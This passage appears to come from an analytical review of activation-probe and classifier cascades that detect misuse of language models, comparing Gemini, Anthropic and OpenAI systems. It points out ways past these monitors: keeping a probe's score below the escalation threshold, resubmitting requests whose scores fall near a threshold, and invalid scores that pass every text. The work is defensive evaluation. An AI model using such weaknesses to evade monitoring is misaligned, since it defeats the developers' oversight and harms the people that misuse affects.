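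The Gemini probe misses 183 of the 431 red-team rewrites. If all 183 scored inside the band and Flash caught them at the same rate as it catches the whole set, the cascade would miss about 38 rewrites, or 9%. If all 183 scored below the band, it would miss at least 42%. Kramár and colleagues don't publish the cascade's misses by attack type, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the actual result.

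The weighted error also doesn't show whether the cascade catches more attacks. If Flash only reduced the probe's false alarms on ordinary traffic to Flash's own level, the weighted error would fall by 0.4 percentage points even if the cascade caught no additional attacks. The paper's introduction claims that the cascade has a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the figure it cites plots weighted error.

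A reviewer should therefore ask for the whole cascade's miss rate on each type of attack. The share of each type that scored below the lower threshold is also useful, since improving the second classifier can't bring the miss rate below that share. Lowering the threshold can, but it also sends more harmless traffic to the second classifier, which uses more compute.

### Anthropic's production system

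The system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only one threshold on the probe's score. If the score rises above it while Claude is answering, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, a separate model that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system flags exchanges with a combined score above 0. If the probe scores an exchange at 4 and the external classifier scores it at −2, the combined score is 1.3 and the system flags the exchange, although the external classifier alone would have let it through. If the probe's score is only 1, the combined score is −0.35 and the system lets the exchange through. In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the language model's classification replaces the probe's, so an attacker whose request scores inside the uncertain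 band needs to fool only the language model.

Without an upper threshold, the external classifier reviews every exchange that the probe escalates, so it can correct false alarms. This adds little computation because exchanges that the probe would confidently flag are rare in real traffic. But an attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold throughout the answer never reaches the external classifier.

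Cunningham and colleagues measured the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning it scored the traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Per million exchanges, that is about 55,000 sent on and 500 flagged. Some of those 500 may be real misuse, so wrongful flags make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

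The table compares the system with the three older designs from Anthropic's live red teaming. Compute is relative to the oldest system.

| System | Compute | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

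The probe accounts for most of the reduction in compute relative to the system with two exchange classifiers. In that system, a small classifier screened all traffic using about a third of the larger one's compute, and about 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. The average compute was therefore equivalent to 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 calls to the larger classifier. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the average is about 0.055 calls. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the reported reduction.

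The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% from an earlier Anthropic publication. But their own version of that older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both exchange systems without a probe refused less often than the production system. Traffic may have differed between the measurements, so small differences are weak evidence.

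### Why a probe complements an external classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also tested pairs of classifiers on their 7,000 red-team exchanges, averaging the raw scores in each pair. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the Haiku classifier paired with a smaller external one.

The likely reason is that the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes. If two classifiers' scores have random errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the error in their average has the standard deviation

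σ_average = σ × √[(1 + ρ)/2]

A second classifier adds very little if it makes most of the same mistakes as the first, even if it is just as accurate. Suppose each classifier alone misses 10% of attacks and their errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ. At the same threshold, the average of the two scores misses 9.4% of attacks if ρ = 0.9, 6.9% if ρ = 0.5, and 3.5% if the errors are independent.

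Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's than between the scores of the two external classifiers. This fits the explanation, although the correlation covers all the scores, not only the mistakes. The probe and the external classifiers were trained on the same exchanges, so the difference probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text.

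The researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the test set, so the published results are somewhat optimistic. For the probe and the Haiku classifier, equal weights did almost as well, which suggests that tuning contributed little. The test also used recorded attacks rather than attempts to fool both classifiers at once, which is a greater concern.

On the same exchanges, a cascade of the two classifiers let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute, which requires sending only about 1% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier. At the production rate of 5.5%, the cascade would use about 1/18 of the compute.

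A cascade can benefit when its classifiers make different mistakes, even if it doesn't average their scores. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues sometimes got slightly better results from a weak classifier followed by a strong one than from the strong one alone. They think the weak classifier filtered out many harmless texts that the strong one would have wrongly flagged. They warn that the gain may disappear if attackers can reliably get past the weak classifier.

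### Scores that change in service

Changes in traffic affect a cascade's cost as well as its errors. If users ask more questions that resemble misuse and the escalation rate rises from 5.5% to 11%, the cost of the external classifier doubles. An operator who raises the escalation threshold to save money will let more attacks skip the second check.

An update to the guarded model can also change a probe's scores, because its weights fit the activations of one particular model. The developer should retrain the probe and set its thresholds again. An external classifier reads text, so it can stay the same, but the developer still needs to retest the combined score.

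Scores can change even when the model and the prompt stay the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. That order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. The number format also affects the rounding. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe on activations produced with one batch size and number format, then tested it with others.

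The table shows how often a probe's classification of the same example changed between two such settings. The last two columns split the examples by whether the model generated the same tokens at the positions checked.

| Where the probe read | All examples | Same tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
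| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone rarely moved a score across the threshold, but it sometimes changed which token the model generated next, after which the two answers diverged. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size caused 25% of examples to diverge by token 20. In a 32-bit format, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

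Verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, so most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy, and AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. At token 20, 2.76% of verdicts changed, while accuracy moved by an average of 0.31 points. Comparing verdicts on individual examples is a better way to check a probe's stability.

Probes that read only the request, such as the Gemini probes, should be affected much less than probes that read the answer. But a changed verdict from an answer probe isn't necessarily an error, because one version of an answer may contain harmful details that another lacks.

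Khatri tested sentiment and spam detection, not misuse, and used batches of at most 16, so the rates can't be applied directly to a misuse detector. Even the 0.08% rate at the end of the prompt is higher than the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flags. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false-alarm rates on harder data. In a cascade, a request that scores close to the lower threshold might be sent to the second classifier on one attempt and allowed through on the next, so an attacker could gain from resubmitting it.

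Khatri also found a more serious failure with a different 16-bit format, in which Gemma 3 4B produced numbers too large to represent and most of its activations became invalid. In standard computer arithmetic, an invalid number is never greater than a threshold, so a probe that flags only scores above a threshold would pass every text. The monitoring software should treat an invalid score as a fault.

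### Activation classifiers in use

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They don't name those versions, give error rates from live traffic or say whether the deployed probes are part of a cascade.

Anthropic appears to have extended its two-stage design to cyber misuse. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The safeguards let users look for weaknesses in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which is more often done to attack systems.

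OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new activation classifiers for two models, Sol and Terra. The classifiers focus on sensitive domains and can intervene while the model is generating an answer. According to NeuralTrust, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it, which would make this a cascade too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to monitor its own models' reasoning and tool use, but that is a different task from detecting misuse by users.

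OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure covers all the cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show how much the activation classifiers contribute. OpenAI acknowledges that the stricter safeguards can also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.
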